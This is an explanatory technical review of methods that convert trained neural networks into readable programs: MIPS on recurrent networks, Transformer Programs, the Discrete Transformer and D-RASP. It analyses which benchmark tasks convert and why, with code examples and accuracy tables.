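When a task involves bits, the hidden states form clusters. For binary addition, the network reads one digit of each number per step, starting with the lowest digits. Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states and found four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, which can represent the four combinations of two bits.

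MIPS doesn't know beforehand what the clusters mean. It knows only which output belongs to each and which cluster follows which. If we call the clusters P, Q, R and S, a network that adds correctly with these four states has the following table:

| Current cluster | Output | Next after digits 0 and 0 | Next after one 0 and one 1 | Next after digits 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | P | Q | R |
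| Q | 1 | P | Q | R |
| R | 0 | Q | R | S |
| S | 1 | Q | R | S |

MIPS then tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters with two bits, a and b, and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. The winner labels P as 00, Q as 10, R as 01 and S as 11. Here a is the output, and b is 1 in the two clusters from which the network carries. With c and d for the incoming digits, everything now depends on how many of b, c and d are 1:

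| b + c + d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next cluster | P | Q | R | S |
| New a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To turn such a table into code, MIPS first writes out every combination of inputs that gives a 1, joined by "or". This always works, but the code is long. If the output depends only on how many inputs are 1, MIPS also tries a formula in their sum, then returns the shortest version. The new b becomes `b + c + d > 1`. The new a is 1 when an odd number of b, c and d are 1, so it becomes `b ^ c ^ d`, where `^` is XOR.

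Finally, MIPS puts these lines into a fixed template, which sets the starting values, loops over the input, updates the variables and collects the outputs. The published program has a loop of exactly ten steps. Written more compactly, and for any length, it is:

```python
def add_bits(s, t):
    # s and t: lists of bits, lowest digit first
    a = b = 0
    ys = []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        a, b = b ^ c ^ d, int(b + c + d > 1)
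        ys.append(a)
    return ys
```

This is the ripple-carry adder, the method that children learn for decimal numbers. To add 3 and 1, the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0:

| Step | c | d | Carry in (old b) | Output (new a) | Carry out (new b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0 from the lowest digit up, which is binary 100, or 4.

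### What the preference for short programs changes

MIPS prefers labels that give short programs. If R were 11 and S were 01, for example, the program would still be correct, but the new a would be `b+c+d==1 or b+c+d==2` and the output would be `a ^ b`. All 24 labellings describe the same clusters and transitions, so choosing the one with the shortest program cannot make the program less faithful to the network's behaviour, but it does affect how people interpret the network. The variable b looks like a carry partly because MIPS selected labels that make it one, without considering where the clusters lie. The clusters form a parallelogram, which suggests that the network may encode two separate bits, but in other tasks the clusters looked more random.

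Trying every labelling is practical only for a few bits. Three bits have 40,320 labellings, and four have about 21 trillion.

MIPS also doesn't always produce a short program. Bitwise AND, which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, needs only `c and d` and no memory, but the program that MIPS extracted has two state variables and an update line with six alternatives. Tracing it shows four states: one for two 0s, one for two 1s, and two for unequal bits. The program chooses between the last two based on whether the previous pair was two 0s, but the choice never affects an answer. Either the network retained some information about the previous pair, or the clustering split one state in two. An additional step that merged states with the same outputs for all later inputs would have removed the distinction. The program's clumsiness is some evidence that it came from the network, since nobody would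 have written it this way from knowledge of the task alone.

### The machine-checked proof of the adder

To prove the extracted adder correct, Michaud and colleagues translated the Python program into Dafny by hand and added statements about what should be true before, during and after the loop. Dafny then checked by automated theorem proving that these statements always hold.

The main statement that must hold on every pass through the loop is that the carry, b, is 1 exactly when at least one of the previous two digits was 1, except when only one of them was 1 and the output digit was also 1. In that case no carry came in, so none goes out. Dafny uses this to prove that the program's output equals the result of Dafny's built-in addition.

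The published Dafny code requires both inputs to have exactly ten digits, although Michaud and colleagues describe the proof as covering any binary numbers. The code's built-in addition also discards a carry out of the tenth digit, as the Python program does, so 1023 + 1 gives 0. The proof therefore shows that the Python program adds modulo 1024.

There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, and a test batch of 65,536 covers at most a sixteenth of them. The proof covers them all, but a computer could also test every pair within seconds. A proof is much more useful for longer numbers, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, too many to test. The statement about the carry refers only to neighbouring digits, so the same argument should work at any length, although the parts of the Dafny code that fix the length at ten would need rewriting.

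Extending the guarantee from the program to the network would take a different proof. It would have to define a region around each of the four clusters and show that, for each pair of digits, the update sends every point in that region to the region of the correct next cluster. The network has about 30 parameters, and the four clusters and four pairs of digits give 16 cases to check. Such a proof would show that small errors can't build up over a long input until the hidden state leaves its cluster. Michaud and colleagues did not attempt one.

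## Which of the 62 MIPS tasks converted and which did not

MIPS produced a correct Python program for 32 of its 62 test tasks. Michaud and colleagues discarded any task on which none of their networks reached 100% accuracy, so a network had learned each of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed to convert.

Each task turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand and kept at most six from any group of similar ones. The overall success rate of 52% depends heavily on that selection, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. For example, six of the 32 successes are sums of the last two to seven numbers, and ten of the 30 failures are additions in different bases or with different moduli.

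### The 32 successes

| Kind of task | Converted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Binary addition; AND, OR, XOR and NOT; parity of the last two bits, the last three, all bits and all zeros; shift by one place; running dot product modulo 2 | 11 |
| Whole numbers, linear rule | Running total; sums of the last two to seven numbers; the current number and the numbers one to five steps back; difference of the last two; free motion, gravity and a spring | 17 |
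| Whole numbers, nonlinear rule | Whether the last two numbers are equal; absolute value; absolute difference of the last two; running total modulo 3 | 4 |

The best predictor of success is whether the network is linear. The published list of network sizes includes 23 networks with no nonlinear step in either the update or the output, and MIPS converted 21 of them but only 11 of the other 39. Linear networks are easy for MIPS because whole-number inputs place their hidden states on a regular grid, and linear regression can then find a formula of any length.

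Several of the linear networks are as small as they can be. To output the number from k steps ago, a network must store that number and every number since, k + 1 in total, and the search found a network with k + 1 hidden numbers every time.

The three motion tasks show what the extracted programs look like. Each input is a push that changes an object's velocity, the velocity changes its position, and the output is the position. Under gravity, the velocity also falls by 1 at every step. Written more compactly, the extracted program is:

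```python
def gravity(s):
    a, b = 72, 513
    ys = []
    for x in s:
        a, b = a - x + 1, -a + b + x + 71
        ys.append(b - 513)
    return ys
```

Here 72 − a is the velocity and b − 513 is the position. The program for the spring, which pulls the object back in proportion to its position, has no variable for velocity. One variable holds 64 minus the current position, and the other holds 57 plus the previous position. This is enough, because the rule is equivalent to

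new position = current position − previous position + push.

A single push of 1 gives the repeating sequence of positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. Both programs are correct. In a linear network, either pair of variables can be converted into the other without changing any output, so the programs' variables aren't evidence that one network uses velocities and the other uses past positions.

The four nonlinear successes have very short formulas: `delta(c-b)`, `abs(b)`, `abs(b-a)` and `(b+a)%3`, where `delta` gives 1 if its argument is 0 and 0 otherwise. Each formula needs only one nonlinear operation, which is built into the formula search.

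### The 30 failures

| Failed tasks | Number | Hidden numbers in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in bases 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 5 | 2 each |
| Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 4 and 67 |
| Binary division by 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 2, 4 and 4 |
| Most frequent number so far, from 0–1, 0–2 and 0–3 | 3 | 1, 4 and 21 |
| Detecting even numbers, counting them, detecting perfect squares | 3 | 5, 4 and 48 |
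| Running minimum and maximum | 2 | 1 each |
| Whether the last three or four bits alternate | 2 | 2 each |
| Balanced parentheses, palindromes | 2 | 1 and 18 |
| Parity of the last four bits | 1 | 3 |
| Parity of the number of bits read | 1 | 1 |
| Difference of the last two absolute values | 1 | 2 |
| Dithering (turning a row of grey pixels into black and white ones with about the same total brightness) | 1 | 81 |
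| Motion in a magnetic field | 1 | 4 |

Michaud and colleagues name two main causes of failure and give an example of each, but they don't assign every failed task to a cause. They also say that many of the failures were narrow.

### Noisy hidden states

The first cause is noise or nonlinearity, which can distort the grid of hidden states. This happened with the task of computing |current| − |previous|, where the resulting table of updates has a few wrong integers. A person can still see the rule, but MIPS accepts only a formula that fits every data point it checks. The researchers suggest extracting the rule from examples with a smaller range of numbers.

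MIPS did convert the very similar task |current − previous|. In that network, the update is linear and the output step takes the absolute value, so the hidden states form a clean grid. In the network MIPS failed to convert, the nonlinear step is in the update. This difference was partly luck, because MIPS ranks networks with a linear output as simpler and such a network could also have computed |current − previous|, but the search found one with a nonlinear output.

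Noise may also explain the failures on detecting even numbers. The rule `delta(x%2)` is simple enough for the formula search to find, and the task needs no memory. But the network has five hidden numbers and 163 neurons in its update, because ReLU neurons need many straight pieces to represent the alternation between even and odd.

Noise is a poor explanation for many of the other failures. Six of the failed networks, including those for addition in bases 3 to 5, have a test loss of zero to the precision reported. The three networks with the highest losses of the 62 (AND, OR and the sum of the last seven numbers) all converted. Test loss is only an indirect measure of noise in the hidden states, but these results don't suggest that the failed networks were generally noisier.

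### Continuous hidden states

The second cause is that a network can compute with continuous values, while MIPS assumes a finite state machine. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures at finding the most frequent number to this, and suggest that a future version of MIPS could use floating-point variables.

The sizes of the networks may explain the problem. The network that outputs whether 0 or 1 has been more frequent so far has one hidden number and a linear output, so its output is its hidden number on another scale. If 1 is ahead, whether by one or by three, the output must round to 1, so it must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. But the hidden number must differ between the two cases, because two more 0s would overturn a lead of one but not a lead of three. The network therefore has to store the size of the lead in differences that disappear when the output is rounded. Those differences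 need not be equal, so the hidden states need not form a grid.

The network for balanced parentheses also has one hidden number and a linear output. It has to record how many parentheses are still open, although the correct output is the same for every count above zero.

A different network could have counted in whole numbers, adding 1 to the lead for every 1 and subtracting 1 for every 0. Its update would be linear, as in the network for |current − previous|, and a nonlinear output would check whether the lead is positive. But MIPS's search for the simplest network ranks a linear output ahead of a linear update, so it may have selected a network that is harder to convert.

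The network for the parity of the last two bits, which has 229 neurons in its update, also squeezes several states into one number, but MIPS still converted it. That task has only four states, so MIPS can treat them as clusters, which don't need to be evenly spaced.

### Formulas that the search cannot reach

MIPS converted binary addition to code but not addition in base 3, although the networks are nearly the same. Both have two hidden numbers and a loss of zero, and the update uses four neurons for binary and five for base 3. The results differ because the formula search always finds a formula for bits, but for other whole numbers with a nonlinear rule it stops at six symbols, counting every variable, constant and operation.

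In base 3, the new digit depends on the two incoming digits and the carry, so its formula is `(b+c+d)%3`, which has seven symbols, compared with five for `(b+a)%3`. The new carry is harder to express because it depends on whether the total is at least 3, and the search has no comparison or whole-number division. Relabelling the states doesn't help, since at least one variable has to reflect whether there is a carry. MIPS would therefore fail on addition in bases 3 to 7 even if it read the hidden states perfectly.

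The same limit rules out the running minimum and maximum. These networks are among the smallest in the benchmark, with one hidden number and two neurons in the update. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks of this kind because they expected ReLU networks to learn them easily. But the formula search has neither minimum nor maximum as an operation. One can write the larger of two numbers as

(a + b + |a − b|) / 2,

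but the part in brackets already takes eight symbols, and the search cannot halve the result. An additional operation for the maximum would probably have been enough to convert both tasks.

### Too many states to label

MIPS converted the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. For the last four, the hidden state must determine the current output and hold the three most recent bits, which the next output depends on. That takes 2 × 8 = 16 states, or four bits, which is too many for MIPS to try every labelling. The parity of the last three bits needs only eight states, which matches the three one-bit variables in the extracted program.

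MIPS also expects the number of clusters to be a power of two, but long division of a binary number by 3 needs six states. Each step doubles the remainder, `r`, adds the next bit, `x`, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 3. A state consists of the last output and one of three remainders. Division by 5 needs ten states and division by 7 needs 14. MIPS might do better by treating `r` as a whole number. The update for division by 3 can then be written `(x-r)%3`, which is short enough for the formula search, although MIPS would also need a formula for the output. The updates for division by 5 and 7, `(r+r+x)%5` and `(r+r+x)%7`, are one symbol too long.

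Detecting whether the last three bits alternate also takes six states. Detecting this for the last four bits takes eight, which MIPS should be able to handle, so its failure on that task must have another cause. A running test for palindromes has to store the whole string, and there are 1,024 strings of ten bits.

### Modulo 3 and modulo 4

Of the running totals modulo 3 to 8, only the total modulo 3 converted. Formula length doesn't explain this, since `(b+a)%4` has as many symbols as `(b+a)%3`, although Michaud and colleagues do not list the constants that the search can use. Noise in the output doesn't explain it either, because the network for modulo 3 has the highest test loss of the six.

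A more likely reason is the size of the hidden state. One number is enough to hold the total for any modulus, but only the network for modulo 3 has just one hidden number. The others have between two and 67. With two hidden numbers, MIPS has to find a formula for each, and `(b+a)%4` covers only one. The second may be a complicated function of the total that the algorithm doesn't need, and MIPS has no step for detecting and dropping such a number. The paper doesn't describe these hidden states, so the networks may also use something like the waves that Rangamani found at modulus 113.

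If the extra numbers are the obstacle, the dividing line between modulo 3 and modulo 4 comes from the training runs. The search tries only five networks of each size, and different random starting weights might have produced a modulo 4 network with a single hidden number.

### Two failures in linear networks

MIPS's failures on the two linear networks it couldn't convert are the hardest to explain by noise or continuous values. One of these networks outputs whether it has read an odd or even number of bits. The values of the bits don't matter, so the correct output is always 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The network has one hidden number and zero loss, and the update `a = 1 - a` would be enough. Yet MIPS converted the harder task of outputting whether the number of zeros is odd or even.

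The other network uses four hidden numbers to simulate motion in a magnetic field. A redesigned transformer in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also fell short of perfect accuracy on this task and on balanced parentheses and division by 3.

Michaud and colleagues do not discuss either failure, but the shortcut MIPS uses for linear networks could explain both. The shortcut measures how far an input moves the hidden state, immediately and at each later step, and takes the longest of these movements as the steps of the grid. In the network that counts bits, the inputs don't move the hidden state at all, so the shortcut finds no grid.

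In the magnetic field task, each simulation step turns the velocity by 45 degrees and makes it √2 times as large. The effect of an input therefore keeps growing, and the oldest inputs produce the longest movements, which are too long to be the steps of the true grid. For a list of ten inputs, a grid built from the two oldest would have cells 2⁸ = 256 times too large, and most hidden states would fall between its points. In the other motion tasks, the update leaves areas unchanged, so even long movements can span a cell of the right size. This explanation follows from the published description of the method, and running the code on the two networks would test it.

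### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Michaud and colleagues also gave the 62 tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. It solved 30.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo did not |
|---|---|---|
| **MIPS solved it** | 19 | 13 |
| **MIPS did not** | 11 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, three parity tasks and all three motion tasks that MIPS converted. The 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved include the running minimum and maximum, division by 3, palindromes and dithering.

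The researchers wanted to know whether MIPS, which uses no human code as training data, could solve any task that the language model could not. They did not intend to show that MIPS is better than a language model, and they write that their benchmark could never show this. Language models have learned from large amounts of human code and can write many programs far beyond anything in the benchmark. The two methods tended slightly to succeed on the same tasks, sharing 19 successes when two unrelated methods with these success rates would be expected to share about 15. The researchers nevertheless call them "highly complementary".

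MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo also worked under very different conditions. MIPS trained its networks for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, with 4,096 examples at each step. GPT-4 Turbo received lists of ten numbers from the training data and had to find a formula, then write it in Python. It had three attempts and needed only one success.

GPT-4 Turbo's results are erratic. It solved addition in base 6 but not in bases 3, 4, 5 or 7, and the sums of the last four to seven numbers but not of the last two or three. The researchers say they judged its code by accuracy on the lists it had seen, so a wrong program could pass, which may partly explain the pattern. For example, it solved the task of detecting four alternating bits but not three. If the first few positions count as 0, a program that always returns 0 gets every output right on 54% of random ten-bit lists in the four-bit task, but on only 17% in the three-bit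 task.

No one appears to have published a rerun with a newer model. The December 2024 journal version repeats the January results, and Zhang and colleagues use the 2024 MIPS scores for their comparison. The 13 tasks are therefore evidence about a language model from early 2024. Most need only a line or two of Python inside a loop, and a current model would probably solve more of them.

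## Transformers redesigned so that code can be read off them

MIPS trains an ordinary recurrent network and then searches its hidden states for discrete variables. Another approach restricts the network before training so that its variables are discrete. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this for transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). After training, a fixed procedure converts their network into Python code that gives the same answers, so match accuracy is 100% by construction. It remains uncertain whether training finds a correct program and whether anyone can understand the code.

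### How a Transformer Program works

An ordinary transformer keeps one vector for each position, in which different pieces of information can overlap. A Transformer Program keeps a list of named variables instead. The list starts with the symbol, its position and a constant 1 for counting. Each component reads a few variables and adds a new one to the list, leaving the old ones unchanged. There are three kinds of component:

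- A categorical attention head copies a value from one position. Its rule pairs each value of one variable with a single value of another, such as "from position 5, go to position 4". If several positions match, the head takes the nearest, and if none match, it takes the first position in the sequence.
- A numerical attention head adds up numbers from all matching positions, which lets it count.
- An MLP is a look-up table with two input variables.

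Finally, a linear classifier uses all the variables to score each possible answer. Its weights remain ordinary real numbers.

Gradual training can't directly adjust a choice such as which variable to read, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of the options. The network has a score for each option, adds random noise, divides by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. Without the noise, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 52% and 48% at temperature 10, but 99.995% and 0.005% at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature during training, called annealing, therefore makes each choice nearly definite. The conversion to Python then keeps only the highest-scoring option.

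One of the simplest learned programs has two attention heads. It reads a sequence such as a1b2b2a and outputs the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier, here 1. The first head copies into each position the symbol just before it. The second finds a position whose preceding symbol matches the current letter and copies the number there. The program made no mistakes on its test data.

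### Accuracy on sorting, counting and brackets

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven harder tasks, with sequences of up to 16 symbols for brackets and 8 for the rest. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, reran these tasks and compared the results with their own modified version:

| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Rerun by Lai-Dang and colleagues | Adaptive version |
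|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79% | 99.74% | 99.99% |
| Count each symbol (histogram) | 100% | 99.94% | 99.95% |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent (double histogram) | 98.40% | 66.78% | 91.81% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.98% | 99.86% |
| List symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 76.44% | 80.80% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 99.69% | 99.93% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 97.98% | 98.14% |

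These figures give the share of output positions that are correct, which can be much higher than the share of answers that are entirely correct. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 Transformer Programs and measured both. Their best program for listing symbols by frequency got 82.9% of positions right but only 16.5% of answers entirely right.

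One histogram program was correct on its whole test sample, but given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered 6 at every position. The code shows that the program counts seven correctly, but its classifier can only output labels from 1 to 6, because no training example had required a 7. A similar program failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with high counts, all five retrained networks were correct on every input. Sorting programs were harder to repair. One turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s, and only one of the five networks trained with the eventual remedy made no errors.

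### Programs that run but are hard to read

For sorting, Friedman and colleagues examined a program of about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. One of its heads uses this rule:

```python
def predicate(position, token):
    if position == 0:
        return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return token == "4"
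    if position == 7:
        return token == "0"
```

If the sequence contains a 1, this head makes 1 a more likely output at the first two positions, and if it contains a 4, the head makes 4 more likely at positions three to six. The program sorts by adding up many such rules of thumb. It lists positions one by one, so it can't generalise to sequences longer than those in training.

The programs for listing symbols by frequency are even longer. Lee and colleagues examined one with 2,145 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs. They could trace why it gave a particular wrong answer, but they did not recover its overall method. Friedman and colleagues describe programs for complex tasks as collections of understandable functions rather than single understandable algorithms. Such a program, like the 16-million-line translation of an ordinary transformer, matches the network exactly but does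 little to explain how it works.

Hand-written RASP programs for sorting and reversing each need only two layers with one head per layer, while the best learned programs used three layers with eight heads per layer. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is training, since for many tasks they could write a perfect program that training did not find.

Later experiments support this. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs on addition, the network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted then got only 14.2% right. On the double histogram, five networks all passed 99.89% accuracy during annealing, but four then lost accuracy, and the final scores ranged from 32% to 100%.

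### The adaptive version and larger inputs

Lai-Dang and colleagues made three changes to improve training and extend what the components can do. As the temperature falls, their method shifts towards a formula that gives weak options a weight of exactly zero. Their categorical heads can combine strict matching with graded scores, and their numerical heads receive information about position. Measured by the number of active rules and operations, the resulting programs were shorter on every task, by as much as a third for listing symbols by frequency.

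The gains in accuracy are less certain. The largest gain is on the double histogram, where the rerun of the original method scored far below the 98.40% Friedman and colleagues had reported. Results on this task vary so much between training runs that much of the gain could be luck. When Lee and colleagues implemented the three changes themselves and tested them on listing symbols by frequency, average accuracy per position was 65.0%, compared with 81.8% for the original method. Their implementation may differ from the original, but the improvement evidently doesn't carry over easily.

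Accuracy falls on larger inputs. The adaptive version reversed sequences of up to 8 symbols from an alphabet of 8 with 99.99% accuracy. Accuracy was 83.11% with sequences of up to 16 symbols, and 59.35% when the alphabet was also increased to 16. Sorting was more accurate, at 87.6% in the largest setting. Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary transformers also got worse on larger inputs, but in the hardest setting they were still more than 50 percentage points more accurate than the programs. This may be partly because the rules and tables grow with the input. A look-up table for two variables has 64 rows if each variable has 8 possible values, and 256 rows if each has 16.

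### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues keep the list of named variables but make every variable a single number. Their Discrete Transformer can therefore work with fractions, and its code can contain formulas instead of lookup tables.

Each attention head selects the current position or an earlier one and copies a number from it unchanged. To choose the position, the head converts the numbers it compares into vectors, scores their similarity, and adds a learned amount that depends on the distance between positions. Small MLPs, called sub-MLPs, do the arithmetic, and each normally takes two numbers and outputs one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the numbers on the list.

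The choices of what to read and where to attend start as mixtures. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, with the same shift towards exact zeros as in the adaptive version. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss fell first and the choices became discrete slightly later. In their experiments, the discrete network performed about as well as the mixture.

They then extract a program in three steps:

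1. **Attention.** They test each head for two patterns on validation data. A head with a fixed offset always copies from the same distance back. A head with a windowed extreme copies the largest or smallest of the last few numbers.
2. **MLPs.** They record each sub-MLP's inputs and outputs and use PySR, a symbolic regression tool, to search for a formula that fits them.
3. **Assembly.** They start from the final weighted sum, drop terms with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its pattern or formula until only the original inputs are left.

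The tests can only find patterns that someone has listed in advance. Some heads matched neither pattern, but these heads did not affect the answer in the benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to add patterns for two more tasks, looking up a value by its key and averaging all numbers so far.

### Parity of the last two bits

The parity of the last two bits is their XOR. In the network that learned it, two heads both copy the previous bit. With their terms combined, the extracted program is:

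```python
def parity_last2(bits):
    previous = 0
    ys = []
    for x in bits:
        m = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
        ys.append(-0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * previous)
        previous = x
    return ys
```

Here m is the formula for the sub-MLP, and the next line is the final weighted sum. The four possible cases give:

| Current bit | Previous bit | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
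| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 |

Rounding gives the correct answers. Multiplying out the brackets gives almost exactly x + y − 2xy, where y is the previous bit. Zhang and colleagues present this formula as the recovered rule.

The rule is correct, but it is weak evidence that the sub-MLP multiplies. Two input bits give only four points to fit, and |x − y| fits them equally well. A small MLP with ReLU neurons can't multiply two numbers exactly over a continuous range, although it can easily produce the right values at four points. Other extracted formulas are even less plausible descriptions of the mechanism. For example, the program for bitwise AND divides one shifted input by the other.

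The choice of formula matters outside the training range. The program for the running total modulo 3 uses two divisions and is correct for every sum in that range, 0 to 4. But if the previous total is 2 and the next number is 3, it gives 1.3, which rounds to 1 instead of 2. The formula `(b+a)%3`, which MIPS found for this task, also works outside the range. Symbolic regression here describes only what each sub-MLP outputs. How the MLP computes those outputs remains as unexplained as it was in the first analysis of modular addition.

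### Results on the MIPS tasks and on continuous values

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 whole-number tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. They left out those, such as palindromes, whose rules PySR can't express. Their programs were perfect on 20 tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS by their count. They were imperfect on all three tasks that MIPS had failed, and also on binary addition, which MIPS had solved:

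| Task | Accuracy of the extracted program |
|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99% |
| Balanced parentheses | 98% |
| Binary division by 3 | 67% |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% |

The fault seems to lie in training, whereas with MIPS it lay in the conversion. For division by 3, the program's typical error is 0.469, which is the square root of the network's training loss of 0.220, so the network was about as wrong as the program. This agreement also suggests that the reported errors compare the programs with the correct answers. They don't give match accuracy between program and network, so small disagreements could go unnoticed.

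The two methods also set up tasks that need memory differently. The Discrete Transformer receives the ten input numbers followed by the answers so far, and predicts the next answer without relying on a hidden state. For a running total, it only has to add the latest answer to the next input, which is always nine places before that answer. The extracted program contains this fixed distance, so it works only for lists of ten numbers.

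This arrangement may explain some of the failures. The remainder after division by 3 and the number of open parentheses don't appear in the answers. In binary addition, the network can work out the carry from the previous two digits and the previous answer, but this takes more steps than adding to a total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

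The Discrete Transformer's clearest advantage is on five tasks with continuous values, to which MIPS doesn't apply. They include a moving average that gives recent numbers more weight, the height of a falling object and an oscillator that gradually loses energy. The programs' typical errors ranged from 0.0000004 for the moving average to 0.009 for the falling object.

### Network size and control over the program

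Zhang and colleagues varied the number of layers, heads and sub-MLPs on three tasks to see how size affects the result. The sum of the last two numbers needs at least one head, the spring simulation needs at least two, and the parity of the last two bits needs at least one head and one sub-MLP. Above these minimums, extraction succeeded with all three random starting points in every setting.

Larger networks produced longer programs because several components learned to do the same thing. The program for the sum of the last two numbers grew from 22 lines to 123 in the largest network. A penalty on the final weights removed much of this redundancy. In a four-layer network, it cut the same program from 78 lines to 22. Large networks also benefited from slower annealing.

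The number of inputs to each sub-MLP matters too. A two-layer network failed to learn the parity of the last three bits when each sub-MLP had two inputs, but succeeded with three. Two inputs should be enough, since one layer can combine two bits and the next can add the third, but training did not find this solution.

Researchers can also influence which program emerges. For the larger of the last two numbers, the usual program computes

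previous + ReLU(current − previous).

When Zhang and colleagues removed the sub-MLPs, the heads learned to select the larger number and copy it. For the spring, the usual program follows the same rule as the MIPS program and needs the last two positions. The researchers then hid those two positions from the network, and it learned an equivalent rule:

new position = new push + previous push − position three steps back.

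Substituting the usual rule into itself once gives this version.

### Evidence about ordinary transformers

A program extracted from a constrained network shows what training can find under those constraints, but an ordinary transformer may solve the same task differently. There is reason to expect this for counting, because a Transformer Program has counting built in through heads that add up matches, while the histogram networks of Behrens and colleagues with ordinary attention needed a start marker or a separate neuron for each symbol. A reader could not tell from the constrained program which of these an ordinary network uses.

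The steering experiments strengthen this objection, because the model learned either arithmetic or copying from the same examples, depending on which components were available. But the experiments are also Zhang and colleagues' best argument for the Discrete Transformer as a controllable testbed. A researcher can change one constraint, train again and compare the two programs, which is a reasonable way to study how a network's design affects the algorithm it learns.

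Constrained networks can also help test interpretability methods, because their programs are known. Lindner and colleagues proposed the same use for compiled transformers, but constrained networks learn their algorithms in training. However, constrained networks exclude the overlapping representations that make ordinary transformers hard to analyse, so a method could pass this test and still fail on an ordinary network.

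Friedman and colleagues instead aim to use the constrained network in place of an ordinary one. The objection is much weaker in that case, if the constrained network performs well enough. It did in a test of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, scoring 76.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. However, ordinary transformers were more accurate on most of the algorithmic tasks.

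## Sorting, counting and copying programs extracted from ordinary transformers

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer are restricted before training so that people can read them afterwards. Huang and colleagues instead train ordinary transformers in the normal way, then convert them into programs in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. Their networks follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but have only one, two or four layers, and each learns a single task.

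### The four operations of D-RASP

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` holds the symbol there and `pos` holds the position's number. Both are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and are otherwise zero. Four operations create everything else:

- `select` scores pairs of positions. It looks up each score in a table, with a row for what the current position holds (the query, `q`) and a column for what an earlier position holds (the key, `k`).
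- `aggregate` converts the scores into weights that sum to one and averages a variable over positions with those weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to give each possible output a score.

The program for finding the most frequent symbol needs only two of these. Without its rule for special markers, it is:

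```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters o, b, r, o, and a separator that marks where the answer should begin. The program has no selector (`s=[]`), so all six positions get equal weight. At the separator, `a1` is therefore 2/6 for o and 1/6 for each of the other symbols. The setting `inp==out` uses each symbol's share as its score, so o scores highest.

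### Rewriting a network exactly

The conversion works because a transformer's vectors are sums. At the first layer, the vector at position i is Et_i + Pp_i, where t_i and p_i are the one-hot vectors for the symbol and the position, and E and P are learned matrices. An attention head scores positions i and j by comparing their vectors through a matrix M, the product of its query and key weights. Multiplying out gives four terms:

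(Et_i + Pp_i)ᵀM(Et_j + Pp_j) = t_iᵀ(EᵀME)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀMP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀME)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀMP)p_j

Each term is a `select`. The table EᵀME, for example, has a row and a column for every symbol. The network's arbitrary internal coordinates cancel out in this product, so the tables are much easier to read than the weights. The tables also stay the same size whether the network's vectors have 16 numbers or 256.

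Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on every entry, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a learned constant, which makes the step linear. Their proof that the program equals the network assumes that this replacement changes nothing. In practice, they require the altered network to match the original's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

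The exact program grows very quickly with depth. Each head can read every existing variable and create a new version of it. The MLP can do the same if the program gives each variable its own function. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables, so the last layer of a four-layer network has 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selectors, which make up nearly all of the network's translation.

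### Pruning and simplifying

The researchers first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, then individual paths through the network, and finally individual selectors, so they never write out the millions of lines.

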